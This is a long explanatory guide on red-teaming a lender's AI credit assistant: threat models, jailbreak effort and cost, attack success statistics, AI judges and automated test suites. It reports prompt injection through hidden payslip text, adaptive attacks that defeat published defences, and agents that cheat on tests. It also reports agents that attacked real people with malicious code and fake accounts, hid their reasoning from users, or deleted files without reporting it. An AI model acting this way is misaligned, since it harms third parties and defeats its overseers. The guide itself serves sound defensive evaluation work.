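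Successful attacks also differ in severity. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a scale modelled on CVSS, the severity scores that the card industry uses to set its pass mark for scans. These scales do not cover loan fraud, but the lender can apply the same reasoning. A line of text that any applicant can copy from a forum is more dangerous than a forgery that takes a specialist a month, even if both win the same loan.

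### The attacker

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what skill, access and money they have. The lender could plan for the most common attacker, the most capable one likely to try, or the worst one imaginable.

The most capable attacker with a plausible motive is usually the best basis for a plan. This is close to the Code of Practice's requirement that testers match the skill of likely misusers. Planning for the common attacker takes little effort and covers most attempts, and Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. But a few skilled fraudsters could cause most of the losses. A foreign intelligence service could probably defeat the lender's defences, but it has no reason to want a consumer loan. Large banks pay for threat intelligence to identify the most capable attacker with a plausible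 motive, while the lender can start with its own fraud records.

| Attacker | Goal | Skill and access | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicant | One loan | Copies hidden text from the internet into a payslip | An evening; almost no money |
| Fraud ring | Many loans | One member understands language models; has stolen identities and can practise on other products that use the same model | Three weeks; €20,000 |
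| Data thief | Other applicants' payslips | Experienced hacker; uses the chat window and uploads | Two weeks; a few thousand euros |
| Dishonest employee | Bribes for passing bad loans | Little technical skill; knows the assistant's instructions and the officers' habits | Months; almost no money |

The lender designs its main test around the fraud ring. A €20,000 budget for the ring is believable because two successful loans would repay it.

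The lender also has to guess how often applicants will attempt an attack. Suppose ten of the 10,000 monthly applications contain hidden instructions and one in ten of those succeeds. The lender then makes one bad loan a month and loses up to €10,000. If a working text spread on social media and 100 applicants a month tried it, the same success rate would cost up to €100,000 a month. The lender has little basis for either guess, so it should test both the clever attack and the crude one that could spread.

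Attackers' skill is becoming harder to estimate because they can use AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI had three OpenAI models attack the network with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

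Fraudsters using the public version of such a model would face the safeguards that AISI had turned off, and breaking into a network is a different task from fooling a credit assistant. Even so, a threat model is probably out of date if it assumes that an amateur can produce only a few crude forgeries. It is also suspect if it includes only attackers the system already resists.

### The boundary

The test could cover only the model or all four areas of OWASP's guide, up to and including the loan officers. Tests of a model are fairly cheap to repeat, and the results are useful to every company that builds on it. A wider test costs more, and its results are harder to reproduce because more things vary between runs.

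Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on the model and misses failures that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. Suppose a lender's AI assistant reads a payslip with hidden text ordering it to approve the loan because the employer has confirmed the applicant's income. The assistant ignores the order, so it passes a test of the model alone. But it copies the claim about the employer into its summary, and a hurried loan officer assumes that a colleague has checked it.

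Beyond a wider test, the paper recommends that red teams start work when a company first considers using AI, ask whether the company needs AI at all, and continue until it retires the system. It draws on cybersecurity practice and systems theory, and does not measure how many failures model-only tests miss. A team with such a broad brief would be hard to budget for, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether the team had finished. The paper's criticism of model-only tests is stronger than its remedy, because a test that leaves out the loan officers can't show how they would respond.

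A model developer should test whether its model obeys instructions hidden in documents, because reading strangers' documents is an obvious use of a language model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models, includes an evaluation of prompt injection. The developer can't be expected to test the lender's file permissions, because it cannot foresee every use or test products that its customers haven't built yet. Majumdar and colleagues write that "no amount of pre-deployment testing can anticipate all potential issues", and call for monitoring after release.

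The lender still has to test the finished system, and it sets the boundary of the test at the officer's decision. The boundary would be too narrow if the lender could tell from the test that an attack had made the model err but not whether a loan would have followed.

The plan also has to state what is out of bounds. During an AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given them that access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring.

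The lender's testers work mostly on a copy of the system with invented applicants and no connection to outside services. The lender first checks that the copy has the same model, instructions and permissions as the live system. The test of loan officers has to use their normal work queue, but a senior manager knows which applications are fake and cancels any loan approved for them before the lender pays it out.

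### The testers' access

Testers can start with only what an applicant sees, or the lender can show them its instructions, filters and logs. Withholding these is realistic and gives some idea of how long an outsider would need, but the card industry's guidance advised against it as a waste of time. A patient fraud ring might also eventually work out the instructions and filters.

Anthropic took the more open approach with British and American government red teams. It gave them direct access to the scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests, and says this helped them refine their attacks. It also found that sustained collaboration let outside testers uncover more complex weaknesses. Both claims come from Anthropic's account of its own programme, which had no comparison group.

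Testers also have to decide whether to switch off some of the defences. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 tests the model without the full set of safeguards on the public version, so it measures one layer of the defence. The lender can also turn off its document filter for part of the test. Comparing the results shows how much depends on the filter, but an attack that succeeds without it doesn't prove that an applicant could get past the full system.

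The lender gives its testers full information and has them record what each attack required, much as bank testers list all the help they were given. If the record shows they spent a week working out which file types the assistant accepts, they had too little access. If the report omits that their best attack needs a staff password, readers will overestimate the danger from applicants.

### Effort as evidence

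Testers can show how hard they tried by reporting the expert time they needed to find a working attack. AISI uses this measure for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. With the second, an expert took more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. That is a large improvement, but it concerns only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found much less progress for some other systems and subjects, and had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head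 of AISI's red team said that the latest models from different providers might take from 30 minutes to five hours to break.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The seven hours in the earlier report came from a test on a different subject, so the slightly shorter time here is not evidence that safeguards got worse.

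These hours also depend on the testers' tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using its own software to send thousands of automated prompts to one system until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. A team without such software might have needed far longer or given up.

Developers disclose effort in other units. OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip of the type it uses as a reference for about 80 years. The card's introduction also says that expert humans and outside testers looked for gaps, but not how many hours they worked. The computing figure shows substantial effort, but not how much of it went into variations of the same idea. It would be more informative alongside the number of jailbreaks found and when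 in the search they appeared.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort by the attacker's cost. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, built a toolkit that automatically combines common jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal attack.

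An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyber alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

A cost in dollars is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, and the ranking of the four models is fairly convincing because they were tested under identical conditions. The absolute costs are less convincing because they assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, so the $14,000 applies only to the techniques in the toolkit.

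Bug bounties instead pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, in a programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An unclaimed reward is good evidence that a system is robust only if many skilled people tried to win it, so a developer that cites one should also disclose how many took part and for how long.

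With all these measures, as with penetration tests, a weak team makes the system look stronger. AISI's figure of seven hours is persuasive partly because its experts broke another system in 10 minutes. The lender can make a similar comparison by having its testers attack a version of the assistant with the filters off. If they need a week to fool that version, their failure to fool the finished one is very weak evidence that the finished one is secure. One successful attack is also a very small sample, and luck affects how soon it comes.

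The lender can't adopt six or seven hours as its own target, because AISI was looking for attacks that work on many requests, and a fraudster needs only one doctored payslip to get through. The strongest safeguards also tend to cover only particular subjects. Anthropic, for example, lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, though it says other classifiers cover some of the topics on that list. A developer's impressive figure for biological weapons is therefore weak evidence about doctored payslips.

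### The lender's plan and stopping rule

The lender hires two testers, one experienced in attacking language models and the other in loan fraud. It measures their work in tester-days (one person working for one day).

| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| Checking the threat model, setting up the copy and attacking it with the filters off | 5 |
| Hidden instructions in uploaded documents | 14 |
| Attempts to reach other applicants' files | 6 |
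| Attacks that use an employee's knowledge | 2 |
| Doctored applications sent to loan officers | 4 |
| Report | 4 |
| Retest after repairs | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Two people could do this in 20 working days, the period the Code of Practice gives as an example, plus the time the lender needs for repairs. The 14 days on hidden instructions roughly match the three weeks the fraud ring's specialist would have. At €1,200 per tester-day, the plan would cost €48,000, about as much as five bad loans would cost the lender. A lender that handled 100 applications a month could reasonably do less, and one whose assistant issued loans without an officer should do more.

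The testers also need to know when they may stop. Stopping at the first successful attack, as in the card industry's example, reveals only one weakness, but it is cheap and makes sense if the lender already plans to rebuild whatever fails. A fixed number of days makes the cost predictable and lets the lender compare this year's test with last year's, though time may run out just as the testers make progress. They could instead continue until they stop finding anything new. The length of the test would then depend on what they find, but a team that ran out of ideas could stop too early, and the lender could face a cost with no set limit.

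The lender sets a minimum testing period and allows a limited extension. The testers spend all 14 days on hidden instructions even if an attack works on the first morning. They save that attack and look for different kinds of weakness, while the lender leaves the copy unchanged. If they find a new kind in the last three days, the lender pays for up to five more days. They stop at once if they reach a real customer's data. A new weakness on the last day of the extension would mean that the limit was too low, and the report should say so instead of presenting the findings as complete.

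### Changes that force a retest

The simplest approach is to retest on a fixed schedule. An annual test is easy to plan and check, but the lender's supplier might replace the model the week after. Retesting after particular events tracks the risk more closely, but only if somebody notices them. The lender's contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model or its safeguards.

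FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) shows why a new version needs testing. A public jailbreak for the previous version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new one without modification. Anyone who had saved the old attack could have discovered this in minutes. But old attacks can't reveal new weaknesses. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier testing and also ran new rounds of automated red teaming.

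The lender can match the size of the retest to the size of the change:

- After a change to the assistant's instructions or filters, one tester spends a day repeating the saved attacks and trying variations.
- After a change of model, or when the assistant starts to accept a new type of document, the testers repeat the 14 days on hidden instructions.
- After the assistant gains a new permission, such as issuing small loans itself, the lender revises the threat model and the whole plan.
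- After a real fraud or a newly published attack of a relevant kind, the testers try it within a week, whatever the calendar says.

Repairs count as changes too. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The lender reserves five days for retesting so that it can verify its own final version. During those days the testers should repeat the successful attacks and also try variations of them.

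If every small edit requires repeating the full test, staff will start describing their changes as too minor to count. The retest has probably become a formality if the saved attacks fail every time and nobody has added a new one for a year.

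## What attack success rates can and cannot show

Suppose the lender's testers upload 600 payslips doctored with hidden instructions, and the assistant recommends approval for none of them. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is zero. Whether the lender's managers can conclude from this that the assistant is secure depends on how the testers chose the payslips. To conclude that it is more secure than a rival's assistant with a published rate of 3%, the managers would also need to know that both companies counted in the same way, and the companies probably didn't.

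### Why two rates are rarely comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack methods often rely on success rates that aren't comparable. They liken this to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

An attack's success rate depends partly on how many tries it gets. A researcher can count a request as successful only if the first response is harmful, or if any of several hundred responses is. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older method. But they generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and picked out the most promising, while they generated only one with the older method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working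 at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may be due more to the extra responses than to a better method.

Success rates also depend on what the attacker asks for. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. That category had the highest success rates on two OpenAI models, over 80%, perhaps partly because the models were right to answer. The lender could make the same mistake if it doctored the payslip of an applicant who qualifies anyway and counted a recommendation to approve as a successful attack, since that recommendation would be correct.

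The system's instructions also affect the measured rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often 22 models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Cheating needs no attacker, but researchers measure it in much the same way as attacks. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. A company that tests its system under strict instructions and sells it with looser ones will therefore publish a lower rate than its customers should expect.

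The choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. With plain instructions, 37.1% of the passes that Kouremetis audited involved cheating. The models passed only 41.5% of their attempts, so passes that involved cheating made up about 15% of all attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs, but 15% is the fairer comparison. The gap is still very large, and different models and closer auditing probably explain much of it.

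To make rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring before they start, including the kinds of attack and what counts as success. Testers should also check that answering each request would be harmful, and report how accurately the judge (the person or program that scores the responses) performs on each system. Without detailed logs, testers often can't correct mistakes in these steps afterwards. The lender should therefore save every payslip, every response and the assistant's settings, because totals of successes and failures alone can't be recalculated using a rival's definitions.

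### What 600 failures establish

Zero successes in 600 attempts can occur even when the true success rate is above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of 600 failures in a row is (1 − p)^600. That probability falls to 5% when p is just under 0.5%. This value is the usual upper bound on the success rate, because 600 straight failures would be even less likely at any higher rate.

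Testers can approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of attempts. This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It also shows how many attempts a given threshold requires. If the lender had promised under Article 9(8) that at most one attack in a thousand would succeed, it would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row to support that claim with 95% confidence. If one attack succeeded, the lender would need about 4,700 attempts in all.

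The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, and that is rarely true. Suppose the testers wrote 20 templates and made 30 variants of each, with different names, fonts and wording. If the assistant resists one variant of a template, it will probably resist the next one too, so the thirtieth variant adds little information. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview 30 people in each of 20 villages. They allow for it by dividing the sample by a "design effect":

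design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 600 payslips then give about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 7 or 8%.

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
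|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 154 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7–8% |
| 1 | 20 | 14–15% |

The lender has to assume a correlation because all 600 results were identical, which leaves no variation to estimate it from. It could look at the attacks its testers made with the filters off, some of which presumably worked, and check whether the successful ones came from a few templates. That is a rough guide at best, since the filters may change the pattern. It would be better to write more templates. Using 200 templates with three variants of each would still take 600 payslips, but at the same correlation the effective sample would be 300 and the upper bound 1%.

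All these bounds apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. Nobody has a list of all the attacks that fraudsters will try next year, so testers can't draw a random sample from it. Fraudsters also look for attacks that work and revise the ones that don't, so the average success rate across the testers' templates can be far below what a determined attacker would achieve.

One successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming aims only to find such attacks, not to measure how often they succeed.

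### When the attacker can try again

The fraud ring needs only one success to get a loan. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts works is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. The lender handles 10,000 applications a month, so 200 made with stolen identities might not stand out. Once the ring finds a wording that works, it can use it again.

The lender should therefore report the chance of at least one success in the number of tries its likely attacker could make, as well as the rate per attempt. This also shows how much limiting tries helps. If identity checks stopped the ring after ten applications, its chance of success would fall from 63% to about 5% without any change to the model.

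Attack success can grow quickly with repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model set to choose its words very randomly. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier found a rate of 31% for the same model with a single response to each request, and 88% with the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two teams used different judges and settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but simple repetition seems to have come close to the best jailbreak.

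In a related experiment with 100 requests, the average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the success rate over 49 tries rose as the model's choices became more random. More requests had gone from almost no chance of working to a small chance. A developer that monitored only the single-try average could miss a change that helped persistent attackers. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these success rates are weak evidence about current models, but the effect of retries doesn't depend on the model's age.

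More recent data come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. In the company's public red-teaming challenge that November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and broke their defences 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

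But attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so if every message had a 2.8% chance, almost all of them should have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, about one in four, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some participants probably sent only a few messages, but skill must also have varied a great deal. A formula that assumes equal chances overstates the danger from an unskilled attacker who repeats a bad idea and understates the danger from a skilled attacker who has found a good one. This is another reason to state which kind of attacker a success rate describes.

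News reports can blur the difference between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for several. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". This probably means that at least one of 15 attempts worked in 94.3% of cases. If so, and if each attempt had the same chance, a single attempt would work about 17% of the time. A reader who took 94.3% as the rate per attempt would overestimate that rate more than fivefold.

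### Errors by AI judges

Testers need a way to decide whether each attack worked. Ordinary software can check whether the lender's assistant recommended approval, but it can't easily detect whether the assistant's summary misleads the loan officer. To score hundreds of summaries, the testers would probably use an AI judge, which is a language model with scoring instructions.

A judge can miss successful attacks or raise false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly scores as failures. Suppose the judge flags 5% of summaries as misleading, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The testers can correct the rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

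true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.03 / 0.78, or about 3.8%. In 1,000 summaries, the judge would correctly flag about 31 misleading ones, wrongly flag about 19 that were fine, and miss about eight misleading ones. More than a third of its flags would be false alarms, because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones.

The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are estimated. If people check 200 failed attacks by hand and find that the judge wrongly flagged four, the best estimate of its specificity is 98%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 95% to over 99%. The corrected success rate would be zero if specificity were 95% and 5.7% if it were 99.5%. For a rare kind of failure, it is usually better to have people read all 50 flagged summaries, which takes an afternoon, and then a random sample of the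 others to look for successful attacks the judge missed.

The same arithmetic can reveal a faulty judge. A judge with 98% specificity should raise about 12 false alarms in 600 attempts even if no attack works. If it raises none, the testers should find out why before treating the result as good news.

Judge errors can also make two equally secure systems appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second. Judge errors do vary between systems in practice. Earlier researchers had noticed that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

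AI judges can still be very good when success is easy to define. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the files that tested their work. The researchers checked an AI judge's verdicts against human review and found the judge highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. This gives the lender a reason to define a misleading summary narrowly, perhaps as one that presents an unverified claim about income as fact.

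A tested model's own account of its behavior is a poor substitute for a judge. When AISI asked models about tests in which they had tried to cheat, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed. AISI suggests that the models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, so their answers don't prove dishonesty. But a tester who relied on those answers would still undercount the cheating.

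A judge also needs to see enough of a run to score it correctly. AISI examined runs in which models continued an act of sabotage they had already reasoned about, and compared their private reasoning with what they told users. The two didn't match in 65% of these runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5 to 8% for two earlier Claude models, and AISI doesn't know why. A judge that read only the messages to users could have scored many of those runs as harmless.

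### Models that recognise a test

A success rate is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. AISI calls this an important limitation of its own work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of human control, such as resisting shutdown.

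A test may understate how badly a model behaves if the model behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching. The July 2026 incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations suggests that a test can also overstate it. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 122 runs of one hacking challenge across several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 came from the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

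Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the challenge in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that the attack rate didn't fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person.

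Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice because in the original incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real. An evaluator who discarded every run with such reasoning would have missed some of the most serious findings.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test. The lower attack rate is consistent with both explanations, which imply very different risks outside the laboratory.

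Mythos 5's rate is uncertain too. It was 9 in 43 runs, or 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 36%. All 43 runs also used the same challenge, so they are good evidence about that challenge but much weaker evidence about how often Mythos 5 would do something similar elsewhere.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and checking whether they succeeded. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built tests whose records models could not reliably tell apart from those of real use. The lender could do something similar without access to the assistant's reasoning, by mixing its doctored applications with anonymised real ones and asking a language model to pick out the fakes. If the model succeeds because every invented applicant has the same employer and a round-number salary, the testers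 should fix that before they trust the results. Otherwise, the assistant might be rejecting the applications because they look fake, which a real fraudster's would not.

### Gray Swan's figures and the missing pass mark

Gray Swan's test of cheating avoids many of these problems. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Every model faces the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

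Attack success rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, but smaller gaps might be, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

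A buyer can't tell from these results which models are good enough, because Gray Swan marks lower rates as better but doesn't set a pass mark for cheating. If a regulator required every model to match the best score, 19 of the 20 would fail, including some that may be suitable for supervised work. A threshold at the middle of the ranking would let half the models pass, however often they cheated.

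A fixed threshold such as 5% would avoid that problem, but it would mean nothing unless the test were named. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI found cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. The differences among those three could easily be due to chance. AISI's tests were hacking challenges, and it counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. The same model could plausibly pass a 5% threshold on Gray Swan's scenarios and fail it on AISI's.

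Even the lowest cheating rate on the tracker could be too high for some uses. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a month and cheats in 0.8% of them would cheat 80 times a month. That may be tolerable if the agent drafts letters that a person reads before they go out, but it may not be if the agent deletes files.

The lender can estimate what doctored payslips would cost it. With ten attempted attacks a month and loans of €10,000, a success rate of 0.5% would cost it up to €500 a month on average, and a rate of 7.5% up to €7,500. Its 600 tests without a successful attack are compatible with either rate, depending on how correlated the results are within templates. It could reasonably decide to accept the smaller loss and spend more on testing to rule out the larger one. It can't set an acceptable rate for leaks of other applicants' payslips in the same way, because most of the harm would fall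 on the applicants.

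## Automated test suites and the risk of empty compliance

Once the lender's testers have written 600 doctored payslips, software can upload them all again every time the assistant changes. An automated test suite, or harness, is software that sends many attack prompts to an AI system and scores the replies. It is the easiest way to repeat a test, and also to produce a report that looks like red teaming when nobody has tried very hard to break the system.

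### From prompt library to scored report

A suite needs a library of attacks, a connection to the target system and a judge to score the replies. The tester chooses the attacks and how many times to repeat each one. The software then sends the prompts, saves the replies, passes them to the judge and adds up the results. The judge can be another language model or a simple rule, such as a search for a forbidden phrase.

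Two well-known free tools are Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. garak runs a large stock of known attacks against a language model, much like a vulnerability scanner. PyRIT lets testers build their own attacks, including ones that take several messages. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) draw on earlier reviews to describe garak as relying heavily on fixed attacks, with a high margin of error, and PyRIT as requiring a lot of prompt writing and lacking formal reports. They had built a rival tool, so they had some reason to stress these faults.

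Their own tool, AVISE, comes with a demonstration suite of 25 conversations. Each one hides a request for criminal instructions behind an innocent pretext, such as a teacher's worry about students with forged passports. A small language model judges whether the final reply contains harmful instructions. AVISE reports the failure rate, a confidence interval and the full logs, and a language model adds a summary and suggested remedies. The researchers ran the suite on nine open models using two graphics processors of a type released in 2016, so hardware is no obstacle for most companies.

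Suites range from a couple of dozen prompts to many thousands, and the cost of running one depends mainly on the price of the target model. Suppose the lender keeps 300 of its payslips and uploads each five times after every change. If an attempt costs two cents and takes 20 seconds, and the software makes ten attempts at once, the 1,500 attempts will cost €30 and take 50 minutes. The lender could run the suite 40 times for the price of one day of a tester's work. Labour would cost more than computing, because someone has to write the payslips, connect the software and read the replies that the judge flags.

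Automated tests cost little to run, so they can cover more variations. A person might try hidden text in a few file formats and two languages, while a suite can try every combination. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, add that manual testing is too slow to repeat often and can be inconsistent. All three work for the IT company Infosys, but few red teamers would dispute this.

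Suites are especially useful for regression checks, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. If an edit to the assistant's instructions lets an old attack through, the lender can find out within the hour and undo the edit. A suite's results are also more reproducible than a red team's, though not perfectly so. Srivastava and colleagues warn auditors that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest using results from several runs as the benchmark.

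A broad suite can still miss the attacks that matter to a particular company. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a banking chatbot needs prompts about banking. The 25 conversations in AVISE's demonstration cover subjects such as pipe bombs and drug smuggling, so the lender's assistant could refuse all of them and still approve a doctored payslip.

### What fixed attacks missed in 12 defences

Most suites contain a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that does not change in response to the system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the system and its defences respond. The difference matters most when developers have seen the list, because they can train a model or filter to stop those attacks without making the system much harder to attack in other ways.

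*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how much static test sets miss. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

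The researchers used existing techniques in a simple loop. The attacker proposed text, scored the system's response, and used the most promising attempts to write new ones. In one version, a language model suggested changes to earlier attempts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model, rewarding it when it made progress. They also recruited human attackers and tried a mathematical search for effective wording, which they found less reliable in general.

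The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. The table compares the benchmark's standard fixed attack with the researchers' own adaptive search. The base model was Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, which shows MetaSecAlign, because that defence is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
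|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter trained on known attacks | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter trained on known attacks | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter trained on known attacks | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
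| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for actions that recur | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained to resist injected instructions | 5% | 96% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The fixed attack succeeded 0% to 28% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, depending on the base model.

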